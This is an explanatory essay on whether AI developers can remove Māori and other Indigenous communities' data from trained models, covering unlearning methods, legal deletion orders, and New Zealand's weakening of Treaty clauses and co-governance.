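If a government agency accepted an iwi's objection and told its supplier to remove the iwi's recordings from a speech model, the supplier might not be able to do it. Whether it can depends mostly on how it built the model, so a community has far more power over training if it sets its terms before training starts.

### Why deleting the file is not enough

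Training adjusts a model's weights in many small steps. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) explains why developers cannot simply reverse them. Each step starts from weights that earlier examples have already shaped, so a single recording influences every later step. The examples also come in random order, so two runs on the same data give different weights. There is no efficient way to calculate what one recording contributed, so the developer cannot subtract its contribution from the weights.

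Some training data also survives more directly in the model. *The Deletion Remedy* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) describes "regurgitation", in which a model responds to a prompt with a near-identical copy of something in its training data. A developer that has erased every recording may therefore still hold parts of those recordings in its model.

Bourtoule and colleagues count unlearning as successful only if the possible models and their probabilities are the same as if the developer had never used the data. Retraining from scratch without the data meets this standard but is expensive. Wilf-Townsend cites estimates of $78 million to train OpenAI's GPT-4 and $191 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Few developers would spend that much to remove one iwi's recordings unless someone forced them to.

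### Keeping the data out of the weights

The strongest option is never to hand over the data. A community that runs its own speech model, as Te Hiku does, possesses it in OCAP's sense and can switch off outsiders' access. Outsiders could still save the transcripts they received and train a rival model on them, so the community also needs a contract that forbids this.

Federated learning looks similar but gives data owners less control. Several owners train one model, and each sends weight updates instead of its data. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) notes that developers of language models have made little use of it, because coordinating the owners adds substantial overhead and the model performs worse. The updates blend into one set of weights, so an owner who leaves still has to ask for unlearning.

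Another option is to keep the data in a searchable store. When a user asks a question, software finds relevant passages in the store and adds them to the model's prompt. A community that runs the store can delete one story, and the next answer won't draw on it. It can also disconnect the store altogether. But the developer must agree not to keep the retrieved passages or train on them, or the material will end up in the weights. A store also works better for facts and texts than for skills, such as recognising speech in a dialect, which a model can't easily get from retrieved passages.

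### A module that can be removed

FlexOlmo is a language model designed to let data owners contribute without sharing their data, and to leave later. It contains several sub-networks, called experts, and a router that chooses which of them process each piece of text. Shi and colleagues built it in four steps:

1. They trained a public model on unrestricted data.
2. For each restricted dataset, they froze a copy of the public model and trained one new expert alongside it.
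3. They gave each expert an entry in the router, which indicates what kind of text suits it.
4. They joined the experts together without pooling the restricted data.

To withdraw a dataset, the developer removes the expert trained on it and that expert's router entry. No other weights were trained on that data, so this also removes its influence, unless the public data contained copies. When Shi and colleagues removed the expert trained on news, the model got worse at writing news but barely changed on other tasks. Adding seven experts raised the average score on 31 tasks from 42.4 to 52.4.

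An expert can leak some of its training data while it is in use. Shi and colleagues gave the model the openings of 10,000 mathematical documents and had it try to complete each one ten times. It closely reproduced 0.7 per cent of the documents, compared with 0.1 per cent for a model that had never seen the mathematical data. *MetaMoE* (2026), which proposes a competing design, says that FlexOlmo's router entries also expose information, because they start as an average of the private data and the owner has to reveal that average.

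The risk could be higher for a language community. Shi and colleagues trained each expert on 50 billion tokens (pieces of words). At 150 words a minute, the 1,381 hours of Māori in Whisper's training data would contain about 12 million words. The developer would have to repeat such a small collection many times during training, which makes memorisation more likely.

Later training can also weaken the separation. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) tested a method that moves knowledge in an existing model into removable experts. One model scored 80.8 per cent on questions about hazardous biology with those experts and 32.4 per cent without them. Guessing would score about 25 per cent. After further training, the model scored 42.8 per cent without the experts. Some of the knowledge had probably spread to the rest of the model, though the training may also have made the model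 better at guessing. A community that contributes an expert should therefore have a say over any later training of the combined model.

Developers can't assume that an ordinary model already contains a separate Māori module. Many large models are divided into components called experts, but *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?* (2026) found that groups of experts that seemed to specialise in a subject or language mostly did not work as separate modules.

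### Twenty shards and 500 recordings

Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a way to retrain with less computation. The developer divides the data into separate parts, called shards, trains a small model on each, and combines the models' answers, for example by majority vote. If someone withdraws a recording, the developer retrains only the model whose shard contained it.

Suppose a developer divides its recordings into 20 equal shards and trains a separate model on each. If a community withdraws 500 recordings that are all in one shard, the developer retrains only one of the 20 models.

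If the developer scattered the recordings at random, each one had a 19 in 20 chance of not being in a particular shard. The chance that a particular shard contains none of the 500 is (19/20)<sup>500</sup>, or about 7 in a trillion, and the chance that at least one of the 20 shards contains none is about 1 in 7 billion. The developer will almost certainly have to retrain everything. Even small requests would require a lot of retraining, since ten scattered recordings would affect eight shards on average.

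The developer therefore has to group data by community before training. Bourtoule and colleagues suggest a similar grouping for companies that expect more withdrawals from some countries than from others. They also divide each shard into slices and save the model before adding each slice. If the community's recordings are in the last slice, the developer can go back to the save just before it and retrain even less.

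However, if all the Māori speech is grouped in one shard, the 19 models trained without it will outvote the one trained on it. The developer could send Māori audio directly to that one model, which would then work much like one of FlexOlmo's experts. Or it could spread the recordings over three shards, in which case a withdrawal would mean retraining 15 per cent of the system.

Sharding had mixed results in tests. With 20 shards, Bourtoule and colleagues handled withdrawals 4.63 times faster than full retraining on shopping records and 2.45 times faster on photos of house numbers, and lost less than two percentage points of accuracy. On ImageNet, a harder set of images, the process was only 1.36 times faster and accuracy fell by 19.45 points, though starting from an already trained model reduced the loss considerably. Sharding also stopped saving time once there were more than about three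 requests per shard, or 60 requests across 20 shards. These were all classification tasks, so the results are limited evidence of how well sharding would work for a large speech or language model.

### Unlearning after the fact

If a developer has already trained a model without modules or shards, the remaining option is approximate unlearning, which changes the existing weights to make the model behave like one that was never trained on the withdrawn data. The simplest method, gradient ascent, runs training in reverse on the withdrawn examples to make the correct answers less likely. Most methods also need the rest of the training data to preserve what the model should keep. *Retain-Free Machine Unlearning for Speech Emotion Recognition* (2025) points out that the developer may have deleted that data or may not be allowed to share it.

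*Towards Privacy-Preserving ASR* (Ok, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested several methods for removing speakers from a trained speech recogniser. The researchers used recordings of 108 English speakers, trained the model on 100 of them and then tried to remove five. For comparison, they also retrained a model without those five. To check for traces, they trained a simple classifier to tell from the model's internal signals whether a speaker had been in the training data. A score near 50 per cent means the classifier was guessing.

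| Version of the model | Word error rate, removed speakers | Word error rate, new speakers | Classifier's score on removed speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8.90% | 7.69% | 60.1% |
| Retrained without the five | 11.05% | 7.06% | 52.7% |
| Gradient ascent | 99.61% | 6.57% | 64.4% |
| SCRUB, an existing method | 99.56% | 6.33% | 43.0% |
| Ok and colleagues' method | 9.55% | 7.30% | 52.6% |

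Gradient ascent and SCRUB made the speech recogniser useless for the people who had withdrawn, and gradient ascent also made their presence in the training data easier to detect. The new method came close to matching retraining, but that result was for five people reading English aloud, with 95 similar speakers left in the training data. If every Māori speaker withdrew, no similar speakers would remain to keep the model working in Māori.

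A community also has to decide what it wants unlearning to achieve. Most people who withdraw a recording presumably still want voice software to understand them. But *Go Beyond Your Means* (2025), which tests removing one speaker from a small version of Whisper, notes that some people may want a system to be unable to transcribe their voice. For them, a 99 per cent error rate in transcribing their speech would mean the unlearning had succeeded.

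### Facts that remain in another language

A language model can lose access to a fact in English and still give it in Spanish. Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*, tested this across 174 combinations of language and script, 101 of them with little training data. They taught models a set of facts in one language, many of them about invented authors. They then applied three unlearning methods in that language, stopping once about 95 per cent of the knowledge was gone by their measure, and asked about the facts in the other languages.

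| Method | Other languages with at least 90% removed | Knowledge left in the worst language |
|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 30.0% | 49.2% |
| GradDiff | 71.1% | 26.2% |
| RMU | 18.0% | 75.4% |

Changing the script of a question could be enough to recover an unlearned fact. In one example, the researchers applied unlearning to questions in Hindi written in the Roman alphabet, and the probability of the correct answer fell from 0.538 to less than 0.001. For the same question in Hindi's own script, the probability fell only from 0.984 to 0.955.

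Skow and colleagues found that repeating the unlearning in every language did more damage to facts the model was supposed to keep. Choosing a few languages carefully reduced the leftover knowledge by 7.8 to 27.3 per cent compared with choosing them at random. A community should therefore insist on tests in its own language, and in any others in which people discuss the material.

Developers can also miss damage caused by unlearning. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) warns that a model can lose closely related, harmless knowledge while its overall test scores remain high. For example, if a developer removed a model's knowledge of a restricted ceremony, the model might get worse at explaining the same community's public customs.

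### How often removed knowledge returns

It often takes very little effort to restore knowledge that has been removed from a model. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, cite an experiment on hazardous biology questions. The model answered 64.4 per cent of them correctly before unlearning and 29.9 per cent afterwards. Researchers then trained it on five examples from the material it was meant to keep, and its score rose to 62.4 per cent, recovering about 94 per cent of the lost accuracy.

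Even unrelated training can restore removed material. *DurableUn* (2026) tested this with 50 steps of further training on 200 general examples. The score on the removed material rose from 0.028 to 0.436 when gradient ascent had been used to remove it, but fell from 0.040 to zero with the paper's own method. The second result is encouraging, but it doesn't show how well the method would withstand a deliberate attempt to restore the data.

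Prompts alone can also recover removed knowledge. The survey *SoK* (2025) describes a study that recovered 54 per cent of it by adding specially chosen text to the prompts, without access to the weights.

Developers often compress a model to run on a phone or laptop by storing its weights with less precision, and the rounding can undo the small changes that unlearning made. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports a method that better withstands compression. After compression, the model's score for word-for-word recall of removed news articles rose from 1.1 to 5.8, while its score for removed books stayed below 1.

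Feng and colleagues argue tests like these can also exaggerate the failure of unlearning, because the test may teach the model the answers. They calculated that one 100-token attack prompt could hold about 1,500 bits of information, slightly more than the 1,430 or so needed to encode the answers it seemed to recover. In their own experiment, a prompt of this kind raised a model's score from 39.9 to 53.8 per cent even though nobody had applied unlearning to that model.

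Their criticism makes the exact recovery rates doubtful, but it doesn't make approximate unlearning a reliable way to honour a refusal. A developer can't prove the data's influence is gone just by showing that the model fails to answer a few questions. If a community has to accept approximate unlearning, it should ask for independent tests of both the original and compressed versions of the model, repeated after every update.

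### Labels that a training pipeline would have to read

All these methods require the developer to know which data belongs to which community. Local Contexts, an organisation that works on Indigenous rights in collections and data, offers digital labels for this purpose. A community can use them to identify itself as the source of a recording and state its rules, such as no commercial use. The labels don't block anyone from copying the file.

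In November 2025, the engineering body IEEE (2025) published a recommended practice for recording the provenance of Indigenous peoples' data, meaning its origin and history of use. Stephanie Russo Carroll, lead author of the CARE paper, led the work (Baker, 2025, *U of A expert leads process to codify the first global standard*). The practice covers both historical collections and new data (GIDA, *IEEE Provenance*). The abstract in Standards Norway's *IEEE 2890* refers to "digitally embedding" the information and to future benefit sharing. The Native Nations Institute's *The World’s First Indigenous Data Standard* lists AI and machine learning among the practice's uses.

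The IEEE provenance standard is free and voluntary, so developers can ignore it. There is no public evidence that any major developer's training pipeline reads these labels or the IEEE provenance fields. To act on them, a pipeline would have to keep the label with the file, recognise it, and apply a rule such as "exclude" or "put in shard 7". Many collectors of web data could lose the label at the first step, because a program that downloads only the audio doesn't copy a label on the catalogue page. Whisper's developers already ran automatic checks on language and transcript quality, so a check for labels would be technically feasible, but it would miss an unlabelled copy on another website.

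### Weights that nobody can recall

A developer that has published a model's weights, as OpenAI did with Whisper, can't enforce a later refusal on other people's copies. The same is true of FlexOlmo, even though its experts can be removed. Shi and colleagues have posted the combined model online, and removing an expert from the official version doesn't remove it from copies other people have.

Publishing the weights also makes approximate unlearning easier to undo. A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for suspicious prompts and prevent outsiders from training it. Anyone who downloads the weights can try the five-example attack as often as they like.

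A community that agrees to training should therefore negotiate separately over whether the model's weights can be published. It could allow the developer to offer the model as a service but require the community's consent before anyone releases the weights. Withholding them would disadvantage local users, because published weights let schools and small organisations run a model cheaply and privately. The community could also agree to the release of a version trained without its most sensitive recordings.

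### Orders to delete a model

If a developer won't delete a model voluntarily, a legal authority may be able to force it to. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, first ordered this in 2019, after Cambridge Analytica deceptively collected data about Facebook users. The order covered any algorithms that came from the data "in whole or in part", according to Wilf-Townsend.

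The photo app Everalbum applied face recognition to users' pictures without giving them the choice it had promised, and kept pictures after people closed their accounts. According to the FTC's announcement of the final settlement, the company had to delete the photos from closed accounts and the models it had developed from users' uploads. Wilf-Townsend lists similar orders against Weight Watchers, the camera maker Ring and the pharmacy chain Rite Aid. Ring could keep a model if deleting it was "technically infeasible".

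The case closest to a dispute over speech data had a weaker result. In 2023 the FTC accused Amazon of unlawfully keeping Alexa recordings of children's voices, which it used to train speech recognition. The order stopped Amazon from using deleted recordings in future models but did not require it to destroy existing models.

An iwi could complain to the FTC but couldn't make it bring a case. The FTC's cases mostly involved companies that deceived their customers or broke children's privacy law. A developer that collected public audio and promised the speakers nothing may have done neither. States can also ask for deletion, as Texas did in a case against Meta over biometric data, and so can private parties. The New York Times used copyright law to ask a court to order the destruction of OpenAI models that incorporate its articles. Copyright law could help a Māori station that owned its recordings,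 but it wouldn't give an iwi rights over the language itself.

When Wilf-Townsend wrote in 2025, no statute dealt specifically with model deletion and no court had ruled on it. He argues that the remedy can be grossly disproportionate, because one unlawful file could require a company to destroy an entire model. He wants courts to consider how much the data contributed to the model, how blameworthy the company was, who would suffer from deletion, and whether a milder remedy would work. Māori speech made up about 0.2 per cent of Whisper's training data, so a court that followed this approach would probably not order OpenAI to destroy the model. A developer that had built a Māori speech model from stolen recordings would be much more likely to face such an order.

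Proportionality disadvantages small peoples because their data will almost always be a tiny part of a large model. Margot Kaminski, reviewing the article for Jotwell, also objects that judging how much value came from unlawful data would be difficult and could remove one of the remedy's main advantages.

The FTC has become less inclined to order deletion. In *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* (Hughes and Whitford, 2026), commissioner Mark Meador says people regard such orders as "the more extreme measures", though he doesn't rule them out. On the same day in March 2026, the FTC announced a settlement with the dating site OkCupid that required no deletion, even though the site had given nearly three million users' photos to the AI company Clarifai in 2014.

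According to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos*, Clarifai deleted the photos and the models it had trained on them, and certified the deletion of the photos to the FTC in April. Deletion is therefore practical for a company that still controls its models. But Clarifai did this 12 years after it got the photos, and nobody knows whether other companies still use models derived from them.

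### Correcting what a model says

Removing data and correcting an output are different tasks, and a community may want only one of them. If a chatbot reveals the location of a secret burial site, the community will want that information removed. If it attributes a well-known carving to the wrong iwi, the community will want the attribution corrected, and deleting the community's own records could make the mistake more likely.

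Adding data is often the best correction, as Te Hiku did when its recogniser began to misspell dialect words. For a factual error, a developer could put the correct account in a searchable store, train the model a little further, or block the answer while it prepares a fix. Training a model to refuse a question can also limit harm, though the information may remain in its weights.

The law could treat the two complaints separately as well. Kaminski describes work by the legal scholar Christina Lee, who distinguishes deletion because a company obtained data unlawfully from deletion because a model does harm. The second resembles a product recall and does not require proof that the data was obtained unlawfully. A recall can also start with a warning or a small repair, and stop sales only if that fails. This would suit a community's complaint that a model keeps getting its names wrong.

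Corrections need checking after each update, because later training can bring an old fault back. A community could prepare test questions or recordings, keep some private so that the developer can't train on them, and require the model to pass before each release. The community would need a contract or a regulator to stop the release of a model that failed.

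## How governments weakened or ended shared authority

A contract or a regulator protects a community only while the law behind it stays in place. In New Zealand, National, ACT and New Zealand First campaigned against co-governance and formed a coalition government in late 2023. Within about three months, Parliament voted to end two of the country's largest experiments in shared authority. In 2026 Cabinet decided to weaken Treaty clauses in many other laws, including the one that governs official data.

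### The health authority and the water groups

The Māori Health Authority began work in July 2022. The Waitangi Tribunal had recommended exploring the idea in 2019, when Māori lived about seven years less than other New Zealanders on average. The authority funded services run by Māori providers, monitored how well the health system served Māori, and prepared the national health plan jointly with the main public health agency. Although a minister appointed its board, the authority was close enough to what Kukutai and colleagues wanted for data that their Māori Data Governance Model cited it.

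The coalition promised to close the authority, arguing that it added bureaucracy and that local providers should make more of the decisions. The Tribunal had scheduled an urgent hearing for 29 February 2024. On 27 February the government introduced its abolition bill, which stopped the hearing because the Tribunal can't inquire into a bill that is before Parliament. Parliament passed the bill the next day without hearing from the public, and the authority closed at the end of June. In November the Tribunal found that the Crown had breached the Treaty, but the authority had already closed. Its two years of operation were too short to show whether it improved anyone's health, so its supporters had few results to defend it with.

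The water reforms were even shorter-lived. A 2022 law moved drinking water, wastewater and stormwater from councils to large regional entities. A group with equal numbers of council and iwi or hapū representatives would oversee each entity, set its priorities and choose the people who appointed its board. If a group couldn't reach consensus, a decision needed 75 per cent of the votes. In a group of twelve that meant nine votes, so any four members could block a proposal, whether they represented councils, iwi or hapū, or a mix.

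Parliament repealed the reforms in February 2024, before the entities had started running any water services. The replacement scheme returned responsibility to councils and did not guarantee iwi any seats. The repeal reflected opposition to co-governance, but also many councils' objections to losing control of pipes and treatment plants that their ratepayers had paid for. The carefully designed voting rule could not stop a new majority in Parliament from repealing the reforms.

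### From "give effect to" to "take into account"

The coalition agreement between National and New Zealand First also promised a review of laws that mention "the principles of the Treaty of Waitangi", with the aim of replacing each mention with specific wording or removing it. Courts and the Tribunal have worked out these principles over five decades, and they include partnership and the active protection of Māori interests.

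The review began with 28 Acts and ended with 19, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Review of legislation including reference to the principles of the Treaty*. On 23 February 2026, Cabinet made three main decisions:

- *A ceiling*: where a law needs to say how strong a Treaty duty is, it should say no more than "take into account". Stronger wording, such as "give effect to", would go.
- *Narrower clauses*: two general duties, one of them in the Data and Statistics Act, would become descriptive clauses, which list the specific sections through which an Act meets the Crown's Treaty responsibilities.
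- *Repeals*: clauses in six Acts would go altogether, including those on plant variety rights and organic products. Two of them duplicate clauses elsewhere in the same Act.

Cabinet also wanted most future laws to follow the same approach. The Spinoff reported in *Treaty clauses to be weakened, repealed despite officials warning of significant risks* that Cabinet didn't announce the decision at the time.

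The change of wording could decide cases. New Zealand's Supreme Court has held, in a dispute over salmon farms, that "give effect to" simply means "implement". In 2018 the court relied on a clause with that wording to order the Department of Conservation to reconsider a ferry company's permit to run tours on two islands near Auckland. Officials had wrongly assumed that they couldn't give the local iwi any preference or consider its economic interests. Officials who only have to take the principles into account must still consider them, but can more easily put other concerns first.

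Parliament has already changed one clause that the review covered. Until late 2025, school boards had to ensure that their schools gave effect to the Treaty. The government removed that duty through a separate education bill. More than a thousand schools then publicly committed to honouring the Treaty anyway, but parents at a school that made no such commitment can no longer invoke the duty.

### What would change for data and digital identity

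Section 14(a) of the Data and Statistics Act 2022 requires the Government Statistician, who runs Stats NZ, to "recognise and respect the Crown's responsibility to give effect to" the Treaty principles by recognising Māori interests listed in the section. When Parliament passed the Act, the responsible minister said that statistics law was recognising the relationship between Māori and the Crown for the first time, according to Scoop's *Data And Statistics Bill Passes Its Third Reading*.

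The duty gives iwi no vote or veto. But if Stats NZ let researchers train a model on census records without considering Māori interests, an iwi could ask a court to rule that the Statistician had breached the duty.

Cabinet wants to replace paragraph (a) with a descriptive clause. Ministers' independent advisory group thought such clauses gave officials "something of a 'safe harbour'". Its report, which Crown Law filed with the Tribunal in *ADDITIONAL DOCUMENTS OF THE CROWN* (2026), cites a 2024 Court of Appeal ruling on climate law. The court held that where Parliament has spelled out how an Act meets the Crown's Treaty obligations, nobody can enforce a wider duty under it. An iwi that objected to the training project would therefore have to identify a specific section that Stats NZ had broken.

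How much iwi would lose depends on which sections the new clause listed, and the ministry's account of the decision doesn't specify them. These may include the duty to engage with Māori, which the Act ties to the five-yearly census. A separate 2026 census bill would instead require engagement every three years from mid-2030, according to the New Zealand Government's disclosure statement. More frequent engagement would be useful but wouldn't give iwi any more power over the outcome.

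The advisory group had recommended talking to Te Mana Raraunga, the Māori data sovereignty network, before changing this Act. Justice minister Paul Goldsmith instead proposed consulting the National Iwi Chairs Forum after Cabinet had decided. The forum does have its own data group, which negotiated the Mana Ōrite agreements.

Much less would change under the Digital Identity Services Trust Framework Act 2023, which governs the accreditation of services that let people prove who they are online. Under section 47, the official who selects the scheme's board must ensure that it includes people with expert knowledge of the Treaty principles. The clause is not on the repeal list, and Goldsmith accepted in his paper that the "take into account" ceiling wouldn't suit rules about appointments, so the likely change is to standardise the wording. Māori would lose little, mainly because the experts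 don't have to be Māori and iwi don't choose them.

### Does a lower standard make the law clearer?

Goldsmith publicly argued for clearer law. In the National Party's *Ensuring Treaty references are consistent* (2026), he complains that over the years Parliament has used "honour", "have regard to", "give effect to" and "take into account" with no consistency, and says that predictable law is a foundation of the country's success.

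The advisory group found many examples that support this. In education law alone, one section requires a council to "acknowledge" the Treaty principles, which may not require it to do anything. Another requires private firms that resolve students' disputes to contribute to a system that "honours" the Treaty. The group thought this was a heavier duty than the one on school boards, and that a firm handling an overseas student's complaint would struggle to know what the duty meant.

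But the group did not recommend the ceiling. It suggested keeping "give effect to" for people who act as part of the Crown and using a weaker standard for bodies that have other factors to weigh. Applied consistently, these two standards would have been about as clear as one. The group also advised against most repeals, because courts would fill the gaps with new rulings and might read an unintended meaning into a clause's removal.

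In his paper to Cabinet, Goldsmith gave a different reason for the ceiling, saying that "give effect to" clauses don't promote "balanced consideration of all relevant factors". This is a reasonable case for weaker duties, but in public the government mostly defended the changes as a matter of consistency.

A review panel in Goldsmith's own ministry found that the analysis was too undeveloped to support an informed decision because ministers had limited the options, time and consultation. The Cabinet paper acknowledged that the changes would disproportionately affect Māori and that officials hadn't been able to fully explore the impacts. Other departments had seen an earlier draft without the repeals or the ceiling.

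The Human Rights Commission also warned that changes meant to simplify the law could create legal confusion, as Tukaki reported in *Human Rights Commission Warns Treaty Clause Changes Could Create Legal Confusion* (2026). The Commission's *What the Treaty clause review means for Māori and Aotearoa New Zealand* lists data among the areas where people could feel the effects in everyday systems. The warning is credible because the government's own advisers had given a similar warning about repeals.

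### Equal citizenship

ACT, a junior partner in the coalition formed in 2023, makes a more fundamental objection to shared authority. It argues for laws based on equal rights and holds that in a free and equal society, elected lawmakers should settle constitutional principles. ACT's *Treaty reference review complete… “Treaty principles” still exist* says that if they don't, courts, officials and activists will keep expanding those principles. The party had tried to define the Treaty principles in its Treaty Principles Bill, which Parliament rejected by 112 votes to 11 in April 2025. The review disappointed ACT because the principles would remain in law without a definition.

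The objection has force in the case of the water groups. Everyone in a region uses the water, and every adult citizen, Māori included, can vote for the council. Iwi and hapū would also have chosen half of the oversight group, giving Māori voters with links to a local iwi a second route to influence that other voters lacked.

Māori usually reply that the iwi seats belong to a party to the Treaty. The Crown made promises to chiefs who already governed their own communities, and a promise between two parties doesn't lapse because one later outnumbers the other. Rawiri Waititi, co-leader of Te Pāti Māori, argues that Parliament could not exist without the Treaty. Article 18 of the UN Declaration supports a similar position by treating representation through a people's own institutions as a right in addition to ordinary citizenship. This reply explains why Māori should have a distinct say, but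 not why that say should be half the seats on a particular body.

Equal voting is also a much weaker argument against the clauses in the review, since a duty on the Statistician to respect Treaty principles gives no one an extra vote. ACT's complaint about judges is more relevant to them, but Parliament enacted all of these clauses and can define any of them more precisely without lowering the standard.

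Opposition parties called the review the defeated bill "by stealth", a phrase Te Ao Māori News' *Labour labels Treaty review disgusting as Government moves to standardise clauses* (2026) attributes to Labour. The comparison is partly fair, since both would limit what courts can do with the Treaty, but the review would not redefine the principles. Te Pāti Māori's *TPM To Entrench Te Tiriti* calls the changes "constitutional vandalism" and says they include repeals in mental health law, but no mental health Act appears on the ministry's repeal list. In the Green Party's *Government announces Treaty Principles Bill by stealth*, co-leader Marama Davidson makes the more practical point that Treaty clauses apply the Crown's promises to decisions that shape families' lives.

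### The Tribunal's report and an unsettled election

The Tribunal had found in an earlier inquiry that the review's purpose and process, as Cabinet set them out in May 2025, would breach the Treaty. Goldsmith acknowledged those findings but changed nothing. In April 2026 claimants from Ngāti Hine, in the north of the country, brought a new case over Cabinet's decision, and 56 others joined as interested parties.

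The Waitangi Tribunal (2026) published its report on 31 July. It found that Cabinet had already breached the Treaty by:

- relying on a flawed rationale without supporting evidence
- failing to inform itself about the effects on Māori
- putting coalition commitments ahead of informed policy
- making its decisions without meaningful engagement with Māori.

It found that enacting the changes would cause further breaches and could lead to poorer health and environmental outcomes. It recommended that the Crown pause the reforms until it had designed any changes with Māori, and that it not repeal or downgrade any Treaty clauses. The findings on process are hard to dispute, because the government's own review panel had reached similar conclusions. The predicted harm to health is less certain, because it would depend on how officials and courts applied the new wording.

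The Tribunal can generally only make recommendations, and the government chose to continue with the reforms. Prime Minister Christopher Luxon said he wanted "clarity and certainty". Goldsmith said the Tribunal tended to say that everything the government did was wrong, and ACT's leader, David Seymour, accused the Tribunal of acting like an alternative government. Labour promised to scrap the reforms. Goldsmith confirmed to Te Ao Māori News that the bill would not pass before the election, and declined to say whether National would abandon the reforms if it governed without New Zealand First.

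The iwi Ngāti Kahungunu launched a national petition against weakening Treaty references (Tukaki, 2026, *Protect Te Tiriti*). It had nearly 53,000 signatures when supporters brought it to Parliament in mid-September (Waenga, 2026, *Shane Jones*). The same week, *MAD END-OF-TERM TIRITI DASH* (Tukaki, 2026) reported three new bills targeting Treaty references. It is unclear whether these were meant to carry out the review, and there is no sign that any of them became law. A bill still before Parliament when it dissolves for an election lapses unless the new Parliament revives it.

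The November election left the outcome open. The coalition won 65 seats, one short of a majority (Reuters, *New Zealand's ruling coalition falls short of majority in election final count*, 2026). It now needs the centrist Opportunity Party, whose leader, Qiulae Wong, had promised to restore Treaty provisions removed from legislation (Tukaki, *Resetting the Relationship*, 2026). Luxon and Wong held their first talks on 29 November, and Luxon's office called them "constructive" (Oliver, *Kingmaker or spoiler*, 2026). Opportunity insists on leaving the Tribunal alone, while ACT campaigned on winding it up (Chapman, *Untangling the spider's web of coalition negotiations*, 2026).

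In early December no new government had formed yet, and section 14 had not changed since Parliament passed it in 2022. Whether it stays unchanged could depend on a single seat.

### Why settlements have lasted longer

The review expressly excluded settlement legislation, including the laws that share authority over Te Urewera and the Waikato and Whanganui rivers.

| Arrangement | Legal basis | Position in early December 2026 |
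|---|---|---|
| Māori Health Authority | Ordinary statute | Parliament abolished it in 2024 |
| Equal seats on regional water groups | Ordinary statute | Parliament repealed them in 2024 |
| School boards' Treaty duty | General clause | Parliament removed it in 2025 |
| Statistician's Treaty duty | General clause | In force; Cabinet has decided to narrow it |
| Te Urewera and the two rivers | Settlement legislation | In force; outside the review |

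New Zealand's Parliament can repeal any settlement law by a simple majority, and no court can strike down the repeal. Settlements' protection is mostly political. In return for a settlement, an iwi gives up its historical claims against the Crown. If Parliament repealed the settlement, the iwi would have a strong case for reopening those claims, and other iwi would have little reason to sign settlements of their own. The Māori Health Authority lacked this protection because its many supporters had not given up anything in exchange for it.

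A government can still weaken a settlement indirectly, by changing the general laws the settlement relies on. The Crown Pastoral Land Act, for example, names nine iwi, all of which have settlements, and one of its Treaty clauses is on the repeal list. The Tribunal had warned that such changes could undermine what iwi had negotiated, and the advisory group recommended consulting settled iwi about them. The group also noted that the government similarly planned to replace the country's main environmental law, a much more important statute, with one that would respect settlements but drop the general Treaty clause.

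Māori rights over data mostly have the weaker kind of protection. Stats NZ's agreement with iwi leaders is neither a settlement nor a statute, so officials could let it lapse without asking Parliament. Iwi could try to negotiate data rights into future settlements, but many have already signed settlements that the Crown regards as full and final.

### The Tłı̨chǫ and the merged board

A Canadian case supports the distinction and also involves the courts. The Tłı̨chǫ, a First Nation in the Northwest Territories, signed a land claims agreement in 2003 that created a regional board to license the use of land and water. They choose as many of its members as the federal and territorial governments do together. In 2014 Canada's Parliament passed a law to merge this board and two others into one board of 11 members, only one of whom the Tłı̨chǫ would choose.

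They sued, and in February 2015 a judge suspended the merger until the court could hear the full case. The judge could delay an Act of Parliament because Canada's constitution protects rights in land claims agreements. The government had a serious argument, since the agreement allowed for a larger board, and no court ruled on who was right. A new government took office later that year, and Parliament repealed the merger in 2019.

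By contrast, the federal grant for First Nations' information governance centres had no such protection when it expired. The Tłı̨chǫ agreement may not have been enough alone, because the Tłı̨chǫ also benefited from a change of government. The injunction kept their board running until then. The Māori Health Authority's supporters could not get an injunction, and they lost their chance at a Tribunal hearing by two days.

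## Whether the precedent carries over to AI developers and other communities

The Tłı̨chǫ could stop the merger of their board because Canada's constitution protects land claims agreements. Patients, workers and disabled people have no such agreement, and the Tłı̨chǫ agreement binds Canada, not AI companies. Indigenous co-governance could therefore fail as a model for AI either when it is extended to communities that aren't peoples or when it is applied to companies instead of governments.

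### What a claim can rest on

An Indigenous people's claim to share in decisions comes from authority it held before the present state existed, and often from a treaty as well. If a hospital trains a model on diabetes patients' records, the patients can complain about privacy or bad results, but they have no prior authority or treaty to cite. On a strict view, the precedent therefore doesn't apply to them, and they should rely on elections, courts and consumer law like everybody else.

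Harm could be another basis for giving people a say. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth et al., 2024), a paper on an experiment at Anthropic, argues that developers anticipate and reduce harms best by working with affected communities, and that the people a system harms most are well placed to recognise the harm. This is a good reason to listen to them, but it doesn't by itself justify giving them a decision right. A developer could learn from deaf users that its captions fail and still release the product. Justifying a veto would take a further principle, such as that nobody should impose a serious risk on people who can't refuse it. Most people accept that principle for surgery, but fewer would accept it for software sold to the general public.

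Contribution is a third possible basis for decision rights. Huang and colleagues point out that language models learn from text by huge numbers of people who have no meaningful part in decisions about those models. The argument is strongest when contributors are few and easy to identify, like the 15 British choirs that recorded material for the Serpentine's model. It is much weaker for a model trained on the web, to which almost everyone has contributed a little.

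German labour law offers good evidence that a group doesn't need sovereignty to have a binding say over some of the software private companies use. Under section 87 of the Works Constitution Act, an employer needs the agreement of the works council elected by its employees before introducing technology designed to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation committee with equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair decides.

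Non-Indigenous communities can get decision-making powers as strong as those of Indigenous peoples, but they have to win them politically. If parliament grants those powers by law, it could later repeal that law. An Indigenous people, by contrast, argues that it is owed a say whether or not the legislature agrees.

### Borrowing the language of sovereignty

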